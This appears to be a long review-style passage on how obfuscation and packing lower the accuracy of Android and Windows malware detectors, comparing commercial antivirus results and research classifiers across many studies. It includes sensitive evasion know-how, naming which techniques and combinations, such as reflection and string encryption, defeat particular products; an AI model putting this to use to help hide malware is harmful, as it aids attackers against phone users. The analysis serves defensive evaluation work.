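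DashO may not be the only cause of these failures. Hammad and colleagues had no source code for the apps, so they had to convert the compiled code to Java bytecode for DashO to process, then convert it back. Allatori's makers traced one of its failures to the program that did the first conversion. Malware authors have their own source code and could probably use DashO without these steps. It is unknown whether anti-malware products would miss the working versions equally often.

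Broken apps didn't always lower the scores. ADAM's apps were among the easiest to detect, but the only ones that installed were those whose files it had merely realigned. If the sample was typical, about 15,000 of ADAM's apps would not install and about 7,600 of DashO's would not run, which is almost a third of the dataset in total. Removing them would take out many of the lowest scores and many of the higher ones, so the average of 67% could rise or fall.

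DroidChameleon is also a doubtful case, because only 83 of its 249 installed apps behaved like the originals. The apps with encrypted strings crashed because DroidChameleon left out the function that decrypts the text. DroidChameleon also produced all the apps with manifest changes and all those with reflection alone, and the published figures don't show how many of each still worked. The manifest result is probably sound, since adding an unused permission should be harmless, but the reflection result is less certain.

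The best evidence that obfuscation hides working malware comes from Apktool and ProGuard. Nearly all the apps processed with these tools ran properly, but the products' average score was 72% on the Apktool apps and 62% on the ProGuard apps. Apktool only disassembled and reassembled the apps, and ProGuard mainly renamed identifiers. Honest developers routinely use ProGuard, so an attacker would need no special tool.

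Products can also miss malware because it is new. The average score on original apps was 87% for those from 2012 and 2013, 70% for 2014 and 2015, and 53% for 2016 and 2017. Obfuscation lowered the last figure to 39%. Hammad and colleagues attribute the lower scores on newer apps to slow signature updates. Many of the older samples also came from collections that vendors had known for years, so a test with mostly old malware overstates how well the products detect current threats.

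### Do combinations do more damage?

Hammad and colleagues report an average score of 61% for both the single strategies that change the bytecode and the combined ones, and conclude that combining techniques generally doesn't help an attacker. Their results table doesn't quite support this, because the averages in it have a mean of about 66% for the seven single strategies and 61% for the 18 combinations. The strategies also came from different tools, and each tool failed on many apps, so the strategies covered different apps. A difference between a single technique and a combination could therefore come from the apps.

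Nawaz et al. (2022), in *On the evaluation of android malware detectors against code-obfuscation techniques*, made a more direct comparison, though on a much smaller scale. They edited the code of 20 malware samples from the Drebin collection to make 700 variants: 400 with one of 20 techniques, 100 with all the techniques from one of five categories, and 200 that combined two categories. They scanned the variants on VirusTotal with ten products.

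The mean detection rate was 83% for single techniques, 73% for one category and 57% for two categories combined. The worst pair was encryption with the category that includes repackaging and manifest changes, which left an average of 39.5%. The paper's text gives the lowest average as 46.5%, but its table includes the 39.5% figure. Sophos still detected 95% of the samples after the repackaging and manifest changes and 80% after encryption, but only 10% after both. It probably had more than one way to recognize most samples, so an attacker had to remove several kinds of evidence at once. Similarly, the invented SMS fraud app passed the classifier only after renaming, string encryption and reflection were combined.

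Nawaz et al. say that Hammad and colleagues applied one technique at a time, but Hammad and colleagues also tested 18 combinations. Nawaz et al. avoid comparing groups made up of different apps, so their study gives better evidence that combinations matter. But each product's detection rate is based on 20 samples, so one sample changes it by five points. They also included no benign apps and report no test of whether the variants still ran. They write that every product detected all the original samples but elsewhere give rates of 90% for Avast and 80% for AVG, so obfuscation does not account for all the missed variants.

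### What has changed since 2018

The higher average results in 2022 don't show that the products had improved since 2018. Nawaz et al. found that the products detected 85% of the samples after manifest changes and 74.5% after string encryption, while the average F-scores in 2018 were 60% and 63%. The malware in the 2022 test was about ten years old, and a detection rate measured without benign apps isn't comparable to an F-score.

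Some products kept the same weakness for years. Dr. Web did poorly against reflection in all four tests from 2014 to 2022 that included it. Maiorca and colleagues found that reflection alone cut its detection rate to below 50%, and Preda and Maggi measured its biggest loss after the group of changes that included reflection. In 2018, its F-score was 40% with reflection but 90% with string encryption and renaming combined. In 2022, it detected 40% of the samples with reflection and all of those with encrypted strings. Dr. Web probably looks for particular calls in the bytecode and relies little on names and text. McAfee remained sensitive to manifest changes, detecting 15% of the altered samples in 2022.

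In the 2026 experiment by Soi and colleagues described earlier, Obfuscapk made fewer products flag the ransomware but more flag the spyware. The experiment is too small to show average detection that year.

Such shifts also matter for learned classifiers whose training labels come from VirusTotal. The rule Liu and colleagues used would exclude the original spyware from the dataset, but would label it malware based on its average number of alerts after obfuscation. It would also label malware that lost all its alerts as benign, so a classifier could learn to associate obfuscation with either class.

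## How far does obfuscation lower the accuracy of research classifiers, and why do studies disagree?

Obfuscation barely lowers the accuracy of some research classifiers and makes others useless. These classifiers have published designs, unlike commercial products, so researchers can often trace a loss in accuracy to the features that caused it. The size of the loss is less certain, because tests of the same detector disagree. Encryption alone cut Drebin's detection rate by more than 21 percentage points in one test, while seven techniques applied together cut it by four points in another.

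### Eight detectors on apps from 2012 to 2015

In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues set out to compare ten detectors published between 2014 and 2019. The same researcher later led the study on feature persistence described earlier. Most of the detectors' original code was not public, so the team wrote its own versions. It dropped two detectors, one because the original paper left out necessary details and the other because the rebuilt version performed far worse than its paper claimed.

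The team trained the remaining eight on 3,360 malicious and 3,360 benign apps from 2012 to 2015, and measured their normal performance on another 1,440 of each. It then transformed a random tenth of the apps from those years with Obfuscapk and AAMO. "Code changes" here combines call indirection, junk code, reordering and reflection. Encryption covers strings, assets and native libraries. Each table cell gives the percentage of malware detected, followed by the percentage of benign apps wrongly flagged.

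| Detector | Reads | Original apps | Renaming | Code changes | Encryption | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroDialysis | Permissions, intent filters | 84.8 / 29.1 | 79.3 / 28.8 | 37.6 / 7.2 | 43.1 / 7.4 | 45.9 / 8.6 |
| BasicBlocks | Short blocks of instructions | 82.3 / 9.7 | 62.4 / 16.3 | 21.1 / 63.1 | 41.8 / 13.7 | 17.2 / 9.5 |
| Drebin | Manifest entries, API calls, strings | 95.3 / 4.3 | 95.0 / 1.2 | 96.8 / 2.5 | 73.8 / 13.8 | 79.6 / 13.6 |
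| DroidDet | Permissions, intents, API calls | 93.6 / 8.8 | 93.1 / 2.8 | 56.0 / 2.4 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 58.6 / 2.9 |
| DroidDetector | Permissions, API calls | 47.2 / 33.5 | 15.4 / 21.6 | 4.9 / 10.2 | 13.3 / 12.6 | 15.7 / 21.1 |
| HMMDetector | Opcode sequences | 82.4 / 56.0 | 89.5 / 48.9 | 89.2 / 78.6 | 80.2 / 68.4 | 91.1 / 77.9 |
| ICCDetector | Intents, components | 80.0 / 9.3 | 24.6 / 3.3 | 66.7 / 2.3 | 66.8 / 2.3 | 27.9 / 2.4 |
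| MaMaDroid | Links between API calls | 93.0 / 8.5 | 73.3 / 3.4 | 73.7 / 4.2 | 92.0 / 3.7 | 53.3 / 4.8 |

Several of the losses are what the detectors' features would suggest. Renaming hurt ICCDetector most, because it depends on component names. Renaming and encryption did not affect DroidDet, but it missed 44% of the malware after the code changes, which include reflection. Renaming and code changes barely affected Drebin, which was the best of the eight detectors on apps that had gone through all three kinds of obfuscation.

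HMMDetector's detection rate rose to 91%, but it also flagged 78% of the benign apps, so it was close to flagging everything. BasicBlocks did worse than chance after the code changes, flagging benign apps at three times the rate it flagged malware. Both results would have looked quite different if the researchers had obfuscated only malware.

With strings and assets encrypted, the detection rate of AndroDialysis roughly halved and its false alarms dropped by three quarters. This is odd because AndroDialysis uses permissions and intent filters, which this encryption should not change. The later persistence study found that every permission and component feature survived encryption. The difference may come from the choice of apps, because Molina-Coronado and colleagues took the baseline from their ordinary test set and the obfuscated figures from a separate sample, so they did not compare each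 app with its own original.

That sample may also overlap with the training data. The researchers write that they always keep test apps out of training, but they describe the obfuscated sample as a random tenth of all the apps from 2012 to 2015. They trained on 70% of the malicious and benign apps from those years. An overlap would help explain why Drebin and DroidDet raised fewer false alarms on renamed apps than on untouched ones.

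### Twelve detectors on the same 1,303 apps

Liu and colleagues made the cleaner comparison because they tested each detector on the same apps throughout. They trained their twelve rebuilt detectors on 14,400 benign and 1,600 malicious apps from 2011 to 2020. They then applied four kinds of obfuscation separately to a test set of 1,800 benign and 200 malicious apps, and kept only the 1,303 apps that were successfully obfuscated in all four ways. The F-scores in the table are low even before obfuscation because only about a tenth of the test apps were malware.

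| Detector | Main input | No obfuscation | Renaming | Encryption | Code changes | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Manifest entries, API calls, strings | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Kim et al. | Seven kinds of feature | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.611 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Xmal | Permissions, API calls | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| RAMDA | Permissions, intents, API calls | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
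| HinDroid | Relations between API calls | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| MalScan | Call graph | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| HomDroid | Call graph | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.706 | 0.728 | 0.739 |
| SDAC | Call sequences | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.552 | 0.495 | 0.552 |
| MaMaDroid | Links between API calls | 0.653 | 0.274 | 0.449 | 0.150 | 0.461 |
| MSDroid | Graphs around sensitive calls | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
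| McLaughlin et al. | Opcode sequences | 0.750 | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.175 | 0.727 |
| DeepRefiner | Manifest entries, bytecode as text | 0.692 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.297 | 0.612 |

Changing the code lowered scores the most on average, but MaMaDroid, McLaughlin et al., DeepRefiner and MSDroid accounted for most of the loss. Seven other detectors lost at most 0.001. If a tenth of the 1,303 apps were malware, a program that flagged every app would score about 0.18, and MaMaDroid and McLaughlin et al. did no better than that after the change. They may have missed nearly all the malware or flagged nearly all the apps.

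Small differences in the table mean little because, with roughly 130 malware samples, each additional missed sample lowers the F-score by about 0.005. HomDroid's gain after renaming comes from a handful of apps.

Obfuscation didn't affect Xmal or RAMDA at all. Liu and colleagues found that both detectors check for a hand-picked list of API calls, most of which belong to Android itself, and the obfuscator left these calls alone. Even its reflection evidently hid few or none of the listed calls. In the persistence study, reflection with DroidChameleon changed most of the decisions of a classifier based on API calls, so Xmal's stability may be due as much to the choice of obfuscator as to the detector. RAMDA was also stable, but its F-score before obfuscation was the second lowest of the twelve detectors.

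The detector by Kim et al. scored highest before encryption and fell below RAMDA after it. The drop is unlikely to have happened because the detector needed the strings that encryption removed. When Liu and colleagues retrained it without any strings, its F-score was 0.725, compared with 0.726 with them. The strings added almost no information to the other features, but the network had learned to use them and made mistakes when they changed. Drebin, by contrast, scored about the same on encrypted apps (0.701) as when it was retrained without strings (0.702).

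### Strings, graphs and pictures

Gao and colleagues tested twelve detectors, five based on strings, two on images and five on graphs. They built eight datasets. Seven each used one obfuscation technique: class renaming, method renaming, reordering, reflection, junk code, string encryption or call indirection. For the eighth, they only took the DEX file apart and put it back together. This dataset is a control, which the two studies above lack. It lets the researchers avoid blaming an obfuscation technique for accuracy that a detector already loses on rebuilt apps.

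Overall, they found that none of the twelve detectors kept its normal performance under challenging conditions, and that the three types differed considerably. This result covers obfuscation, newer apps and adversarial examples together, so it doesn't mean that obfuscation alone reduced every detector's performance. Liu and colleagues also object that the test sets were balanced, which makes detection look easier than it is in practice.

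Their grouping is helpful for describing detectors but a poor guide to which ones will fail. MaMaDroid, MSDroid, MalScan and HomDroid all start from the call graph, yet in the twelve-detector test the first two collapsed and the other two barely changed. The features they take from the graph matter more. MalScan measures how central certain sensitive Android calls are. The simpler version of MaMaDroid, as Gao and colleagues describe it, sorts all methods into eleven groups: nine from Android's documentation, one for the app's own code and one for code with obfuscated names. Renaming moves the app's own methods from the own-code group to the obfuscated group, which changes the probabilities MaMaDroid uses as features throughout, although the app still makes the same calls.

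### DexRay, with and without obfuscated training apps

Image-based detection gives the most extreme result. *DexRay* (Daoudi, Samhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberately simple detector that joins an app's DEX files into one sequence of bytes, turns each byte into a grey pixel, and shrinks the sequence to a strip one pixel high and 16,384 pixels wide. A convolutional network, which learns to recognise local patterns, then classifies the strip. For an app with 8 megabytes of bytecode, each pixel represents 512 bytes. If an obfuscator inserts a method near the start of the file, everything after it shifts.

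The team used 61,809 malicious and 96,994 benign apps compiled between January 2019 and May 2020. It ran Obfuscapk on all of them with seven techniques at once: class, field and method renaming, string encryption, method overloading, call indirection and reflection. It trained DexRay and Drebin on 80% of the original apps, tested them on another 10%, and repeated this ten times with new splits.

| Training apps | Detector | Malware detected, original | Malware detected, obfuscated |
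|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | DexRay | 95% | 13% |
| Originals only | Drebin | 94% | 90% |
| Plus obfuscated versions of a quarter of them | DexRay | 94% | 92% |
| Plus obfuscated versions of a quarter of them | Drebin | 94% | 93% |
| Plus obfuscated versions of all of them | DexRay | 94% | 94% |
| Plus obfuscated versions of all of them | Drebin | 94% | 94% |

When trained only on unobfuscated apps, DexRay classified nearly every obfuscated app as benign. Its accuracy was 64%, compared with 61% for labeling every app benign. Including the original versions of the obfuscated apps in the training set helped very little, as DexRay still detected only 17% of the malware among the obfuscated versions.

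DexRay's recovery after retraining is impressive, especially since a quarter of the obfuscated versions was nearly enough and detection of the original apps stayed the same. But the added training apps were obfuscated with the same tool, Obfuscapk, and the same seven techniques as the test apps. The network may have learned to recognize Obfuscapk's output, and the experiment doesn't include a second tool. Daoudi and colleagues concede that their "non-obfuscated" apps may include obfuscated ones, which is almost certain for apps of those years. Training on those apps hadn't prepared DexRay for Obfuscapk, so there is reason to doubt that training on one tool's output would prepare it for another's.

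### Tests since 2025

The image classifier that Doan and colleagues tested in 2025 lost only about four points of F-score after code changes, far less than DexRay, although both teams used Obfuscapk. The tests used different apps and different mixes of techniques, and the DexRay test included reflection and string encryption as well as renaming. Neither test shows whether images of bytecode are a robust input. Reflection also ruined the graph-based detector in *VOLTRON*.

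The 2026 comparison of twelve detectors by Liu and colleagues includes none newer than the early 2020s, and its obfuscated apps date from 2020 or earlier. The researchers collected 7,911 apps from 2021 to 2024 to check their main results, but they didn't repeat the obfuscation test on these, arguing that robustness depends less on the period. They should have tested that assumption, since obfuscation became more common over that decade.

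Evidence on how well detectors built on language models handle obfuscated malware appears to be missing. Tegegn and Rubin ran six detectors on apps from 2011 to 2023, including DetectBERT, which uses a language model to represent an app's code. They varied the period and source of the apps but did not obfuscate any. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* tested whether language models could recognise obfuscation, which a model can do well without being able to tell whether the hidden code is harmful. Tegegn and Rubin also point out that an app can run to millions of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and that reading all of it takes a lot of computation. They expect such models to be more useful for examining apps that a less computationally demanding classifier has already selected.

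Language models that read code as text might lose less accuracy from renaming than DeepRefiner did, because they were trained on a lot of obfuscated code, or they might fail in much the same way. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### The same detector with different results

Drebin appears in nearly every study, so it best shows how much results vary between studies. All figures below are malware detection rates.

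| Test | Apps from | Obfuscation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molina-Coronado and colleagues, 2022 | 2012–2015 | Encryption | 95% | 74% |
| Molina-Coronado and colleagues, 2022 | 2012–2015 | Renaming, code changes and encryption | 95% | 80% |
| Daoudi and colleagues | 2019–2020 | Seven techniques together | 94% | 90% |
| The 2025 persistence study | AndroZoo apps without signs of obfuscation | Five techniques, applied separately | 91% | 88% |

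Encryption alone lowered accuracy more than encryption combined with two other techniques, which suggests that the rows differ in something besides the techniques, possibly the training data. Daoudi and colleagues trained on about 127,000 recent apps, while the 2022 study trained on 6,720 older ones. A classifier trained on many apps that hide their strings may learn to put more weight on the manifest.

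Tools that claim to do the same thing also differ, as the earlier comparison of Obfuscapk and DroidChameleon showed for reflection. The studies add to the problem by grouping techniques differently. The 2022 study includes reflection in "code changes", while Liu and colleagues put it in a separate column. The two "code changes" columns therefore report results for different treatments.

MaMaDroid's results are harder to reconcile. Code changes lowered its detection rate from 93.0% to 73.7% in the 2022 study, while its F-score in the twelve-detector test fell from 0.653 to 0.150. Some of that difference could come from using different measures. On a balanced test set, the 2022 rates correspond to an F-score of 0.92 before the changes and 0.83 after. If only a tenth of the apps were malware, the same rates would give 0.69 before and 0.70 after, because the detector found far less malware but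 also raised half as many false alarms, and with so many benign apps the two effects cancel. The F-score can therefore hide a 19-point loss in detection rate, but the choice of measure can't explain a fall to 0.150, so MaMaDroid must have behaved differently in the two tests. The obfuscation tool, the share of malware in training and details of the rebuilt detector are all possible reasons, but the studies don't show which is responsible.

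### Apps that the tool cannot process

Obfuscators fail on many apps, so researchers can only test a detector on the rest. Liu and colleagues lost 697 of their 2,000 test apps this way. In the DexRay study, Obfuscapk failed on 13% of the malware and 26% of the benign apps, which by itself raised the share of malware in the dataset from 35% to 38%.

An invented example shows how obfuscator failures can affect a detection rate. A collection has 1,000 malware samples. The classifier detects 95% of the 600 simple samples before obfuscation and 85% after it. The other 400 are complex apps with many libraries, of which the classifier detects 70% before obfuscation and would detect 40% after it. The obfuscator works on 90% of the simple samples but only a quarter of the complex ones.

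| | Simple malware | Complex malware | All malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Detected before obfuscation | 570 | 280 | 850 (85%) |
| Detected after, if the tool never failed | 510 | 160 | 670 (67%) |
| Samples the tool can process | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Of these, detected before obfuscation | 513 | 70 | 583 (91%) |
| Of these, detected after obfuscation | 459 | 40 | 499 (78%) |

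Obfuscation would actually lower this classifier's detection rate by 18 points, from 85% to 67%. A researcher who compares the obfuscated apps with the published rate for the whole collection sees a drop of only 7 points, from 85% to 78%. Comparing them with the originals of the same 640 samples gives a drop of 13 points, which is closer but still too low, because most of the samples that obfuscation affects most are missing from the 640. If the tool had failed mainly on simple malware, the estimate would be too high instead.

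The twelve-detector study can be checked for this effect because it gives F-scores without obfuscation for both the full test set and the 1,303 surviving apps. Eight of the twelve detectors did better on the survivors. SDAC gained 0.041, McLaughlin et al. 0.036 and DeepRefiner 0.035, while no detector lost more than 0.009. The surviving apps were probably somewhat easier to classify, although a change in the share of malware would also move the F-score. They may also be older, because the average app in the full collection grew from 2.3 megabytes in 2011 to 16.7 in 2020, and a tool has more chances to fail on a larger app.

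Whether the missing apps should count is debatable, but 67% is the safer figure to plan for because malware authors have their own source code and a choice of tools. If they had only the study's tool, they couldn't obfuscate those apps either, and 78% would be the right figure for the malware that reaches phones.

### Old apps, obfuscated originals and uncertain labels

Classifiers also lose accuracy as apps change over time, even without obfuscation. Molina-Coronado and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on apps from 2016 to 2019. Drebin detected 79% of the malware and flagged 17% of the benign apps. Its results were about as poor on apps from the training years after all three kinds of obfuscation. A study that trains on old apps and tests on newer, obfuscated ones therefore measures the combined effect of ageing and obfuscation. The loss from ageing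 also varies. DexRay lost no accuracy when trained on apps from 2019 and tested on apps from 2020, but one year is a short gap.

When the original apps already contain obfuscation, the measured loss is usually too small. Suppose that renaming lowers a classifier's score by 20 points, and that half of the "clean" malware already had renamed code. Renaming that half again changes little, so the measured loss is about 10 points. The baseline is also too low, because it includes apps that the classifier already classifies less accurately. The persistence study tried to avoid this by filtering out suspicious apps with APKiD. The other tests of published detectors described in this section report no such filter.

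The baseline also depends on the labels. Molina-Coronado and colleagues trained Drebin repeatedly, each time raising the number of VirusTotal alerts needed to label an app as malware. Going from one alert to six raised its detection rate from 73% to 92% and lowered its false alarm rate from 23% to 6%. The DexRay study required two alerts, the twelve-detector study four and the 2022 study seven. Stricter rules leave malware that is easier to recognise, and it may also be easier to recognise after obfuscation, but none of these three studies tested that.

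Near-copies of the same app also distort the results. In the 2022 study, removing apps with identical counts of API calls cut the malware samples from 4,800 to 2,588, but the benign apps only from 4,800 to 4,291. If obfuscation changes the verdict on a sample that occurs thirty times, that change is counted thirty times in the detection rate.

The program used to read the APK also affects detection rates. Liu and colleagues extracted API calls and permissions from the same 4,000 apps with Androguard and with Apktool. From one app, Androguard recovered 15 API calls that Apktool missed. A random forest trained on Androguard's features detected 97.5% of the test malware, and one trained on Apktool's features detected 80%. The test had only 40 malware samples, so the gap is seven apps, but it appeared even though the files were unmodified. Obfuscated files are harder to read, so a weak extractor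 could easily add its own failures to the losses that researchers attribute to obfuscation.

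## Do classifiers mistake obfuscation for malice?

Some classifiers do, depending mostly on which apps they were trained on. When packing or obfuscation is much more common in the training malware than in the benign training apps, a classifier learns to treat a packer's loader or a reflective call as evidence of malice. It catches some malware this way, though for a reason unrelated to what the malware does, and it also flags benign apps whose developers use the same tools. DexRay, trained only on unobfuscated apps, made the opposite mistake and classified nearly every obfuscated app as benign.

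Machine-learning researchers call such a regularity a shortcut. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the classifier reaches them, so it does not penalize a rule that works only on the training apps. Packing is also easy to learn to recognize. In *An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification*, Kim, Moon and Choi (2022) distinguished packed from unpacked Windows programs with 99.67% accuracy using only 20 features.

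### What packing is worth as evidence

The strength of the evidence depends on three numbers: the share of malware that is packed (m), the share of benign apps that are packed (b), and the share of all apps that are malware (p). The probability that a packed app is malware is

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × b).

If half the apps in a training set are malware, and 60% of the malware and 10% of the benign apps are packed, the probability that a packed app is malware is 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86. If only 1% of the apps in a market are malware, and 60% of the malware and 25% of the benign apps are packed, that probability is 0.006 / 0.2535, or 0.024.

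| | Training set | Market |
|---|---|---|
| All apps | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Malware | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Packed malware | 3,000 | 600 |
| Benign apps | 5,000 | 99,000 |
| Packed benign apps | 500 | 24,750 |
| Share of packed apps that are malware | 86% | 2.4% |

A classifier that flagged every packed app and no others would seem to perform fairly well on test apps from the same collection, detecting 60% of the malware and wrongly flagging 10% of the benign apps. In the market it would still detect 60% of the malware, but it would wrongly flag 25% of the benign apps, or about 41 benign apps for each malicious app it detected.

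The probability falls from 0.86 mostly because malware is rare. If benign developers in the market packed only 10% of their apps, it would be 0.057. They pack more than that, which cuts the figure by more than half. Neither effect appears in a test set with the same mix as the training set.

Real classifiers weigh packing together with other features, so the damage is usually smaller than in this extreme case. But packing can still decide individual verdicts. In the earlier worked score, raising the weight of reflection from 0.3 to 0.8 was enough to flag a benign app.

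### Different training mixes on Windows programs

The best controlled experiment on this question used Windows programs. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, collected 50,724 programs in circulation in 2017: 4,396 unpacked benign ones, 12,647 packed benign ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They ran the programs in a sandbox to help identify those that unpacked themselves, and dropped every program whose label their sources disagreed on. They then applied nine widely used packers, some commercial and some free, to the whole collection to create a second set, the lab set, in which they knew every file's packer.

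They extracted 56,543 static features and trained a random forest on equal numbers of malicious and benign programs. Other learning methods gave similar results. Since all the malware was packed, they mainly varied the benign half of the training data.

| Benign training programs | Test programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | Packed benign programs from circulation | 23.4% wrongly flagged |
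| Unpacked | Benign programs packed in the lab | 99.8% wrongly flagged |
| Packed in the lab with the same nine packers as the malware | Benign programs packed in the lab | 16.0% wrongly flagged |
| Packed with four packers, while the malware had the other five | Both classes, with the packers swapped | 0.01% to 12.6% classified correctly |

The classifier in the first row did well by the usual standards, wrongly flagging 2.6% of new unpacked benign programs and missing 3.8% of new packed malware. The problem appeared only when it was tested on packed benign programs, a test that many published evaluations leave out. Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on static detection of Windows malware. Ten did not mention packing or obfuscation, and seven claimed to handle packed files without discussing whether packing was unevenly distributed in their data.

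The gap between the first two rows probably comes from the choice of packers. In the wild, benign and malicious programs use partly different packers, so a packed benign program carries only some of the traces that the classifier has linked to malware. In the lab set, both kinds of program used the same packers, and the classifier flagged nearly everything.

The clearest result is in the last row, where the classifier's accuracy stayed below 13%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did worse than chance because it had learned to sort programs by packer. In a separate test, the researchers trained it to identify a file's packer, and it did so with precision and recall above 99.99%.

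On the lab set, the random forest also used more features when some benign training programs were packed. It used 3,019 when none were packed and 8,015 when a fifth were. Apparently a few thousand features were enough to recognize the packers, and the classifier needed the rest only when packing alone no longer distinguished malware from benign programs.

Some of what the classifier learned instead came not from behavior but from remnants of the original program that packers leave behind, such as parts of the file header or one imported function from each library. When trained and tested on a single packer at a time, it wrongly flagged 3.5% to 9.9% of benign programs and missed 2.7% to 8.9% of malware. Some of the most useful remnants were the headers of compressed CAB archives stored inside the programs. The original collection had about twice as many malicious programs as benign ones, but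 6,717 benign programs contained these headers, compared with 1,269 malicious ones. A CAB archive does not show that a program is benign, so the classifier had partly replaced one shortcut with a less obvious one.

### Packers missing from the training data

Aghakhani and colleagues also trained the classifier on eight of the nine packers, in equal amounts for both classes, and tested it on the ninth. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of the benign programs packed with Petite, 43.7% with tElock, 47.5% with PECompact and 83.1% with kkrunchy. It missed less than 5% of the malware in every case, so its errors on unfamiliar packers were mainly false positives.

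The errors shifted toward missed malware when the researchers trained the classifier on the lab set and tested it on packed programs found in the wild. It missed about 42% of the malware and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the benign programs. Malware authors often write their own packers, which the nine in the lab did not represent. An unfamiliar packer can therefore push the verdict toward malicious or benign, and balancing the training set for known packers does not determine which.

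The researchers' own packer, AES-Encrypter, encrypts the whole program and so removes nearly all the remnants. A classifier trained and tested on its output was 72.7% accurate, but only because benign programs in the collection tended to be larger, which affected the size and randomness of the encrypted files. With those two features removed and the others reselected using balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%.

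When a packer leaves a classifier's features with no information about whether a program is malicious, the verdict depends on how common malware is and how serious each kind of error is. If 1% of programs are malicious, passing them all would produce far fewer errors than flagging them all. A detector could also withhold its verdict. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a classifier facing such a packer has no choice but to call every sample malicious.

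### How strong the shortcut is in ordinary training data

An earlier test measured the shortcut in models whose training data had not been designed to produce it. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained two classifiers on about two million Windows programs, half of them malware. One used short byte sequences (n-grams), and the other, MalConv, was a neural network that read the whole file. They then packed a test set of about 80,000 benign and malicious files with UPX, a popular packer. They also tested four commercial anti-virus products.

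| Detector | Benign files wrongly flagged, original | Benign files wrongly flagged, packed | Malware detected, original | Malware detected, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 7.9% | 25.2% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 31.9% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Product 1 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 99.5% | 60.8% |
| Product 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Product 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 80.5% | 57.6% |
| Product 4 | 6.2% | 6.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

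False alarms from both learned models roughly tripled. Fleshman and colleagues attribute this "most likely" to training data in which most packed files were malicious, but they did not test this by retraining the models on a different mix. The models treated packing as only partial evidence of malware. A model that equated the two would have flagged nearly all packed files, but these models still classified about 70% of the packed benign files as benign and missed slightly more malware than before.

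The products mostly made the opposite error and missed packed malware. The paper's text attributes this to a higher false positive rate, but its results contradict that. Product 4's results hardly changed, probably because it can unpack UPX.

Packing may matter less than these two studies suggest. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, trained classifiers on 67,000 malware samples, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign programs. They found no correlation between packing and classification accuracy. Nine of the ten families that their static classifier detected least often had packing rates below 20%.

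This result conflicts less with the others than it appears to. Signature tools found a packer or protector in only 22% of the malware, so a classifier that relied on packing would have missed most of it. The per-family figures also measure only malware detection, and a classifier that treats packing as a sign of malice can do well on heavily packed families and still flag packed benign apps. The study is better evidence that a varied collection weakens this shortcut than that the shortcut doesn't exist.

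### What carries over to Android

The reasoning about training mixes doesn't depend on the file format. If most packed apps in an Android training set are malware, a classifier can learn to treat the loader as a sign of malware, as classifiers did with Windows packers. Aghakhani and colleagues say only that their hypothesis might apply to Android. There appears to be no comparable experiment that varies the share of packed benign apps in the training set of an Android research classifier.

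The Windows error rates should not be applied to Android. A packed Android app's manifest stays readable, and its permissions and components describe the app better than a CAB header does. The closest Windows equivalent is the list of imported system functions, which several packers destroy. Those features no longer helped the classifier on samples packed with tElock, Themida or kkrunchy. An Android classifier that uses the manifest therefore needs to rely less on packing as a sign of malice, although some packers add their own permissions, which makes the manifest less reliable.

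Packing is also more common in malware than in benign software. In a security vendor's data reported by Aghakhani and colleagues, about 75% of malicious Windows programs and up to 50% of benign ones were packed. On Android the difference can be much larger if the benign training apps come from Google Play, where packing is very rare.

The experiment with swapped packers may be the most relevant to Android. Packed Android malware often uses custom packers, whereas honest developers mostly use commercial services. A classifier trained on such apps could learn to treat commercial packers as safe and unknown ones as dangerous. It would then be more likely to miss malware that got through a commercial service's screening. Nobody seems to have tested this on Android, but the Windows result makes it plausible.

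Reflection and string encryption can produce the same error without any packer. Among commercial products, AVG flagged 307 benign apps after reflection was added. The evidence for research classifiers is less direct. In the 2022 comparison, BasicBlocks and HMMDetector flagged most benign apps after code changes, but their training data contained no apps that the researchers had obfuscated. Those false alarms probably came from unfamiliar opcode sequences, so training on more benign apps with junk code might help even if obfuscation was equally common in both classes.

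### Labels that react to packers

Android classifiers can also learn the shortcut from their labels. In *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) packed 15,595 apps with the publicly available packer Bangcle and scanned them on VirusTotal. For each antivirus product, they counted how many previously unflagged apps it flagged after packing. Since packing also requires a new signature, they repeated the count for apps they only re-signed.

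| Product | Newly flagged after packing | Newly flagged after re-signing alone |
|---|---|---|
| K7GW | 100% | 36.0% |
| ESET-NOD32 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Ikarus | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Trustlook | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Microsoft | 73.2% | 11.6% |
| Fortinet | 9.4% | 6.5% |

Trustlook, which is based on machine learning, flagged more apps after re-signing alone than after packing, so its results may not show that it mistakes packing for malice. Packing clearly increased the number of apps flagged by K7GW, ESET-NOD32, Ikarus and Microsoft. Most of the 66 products in the study flagged almost no additional apps.

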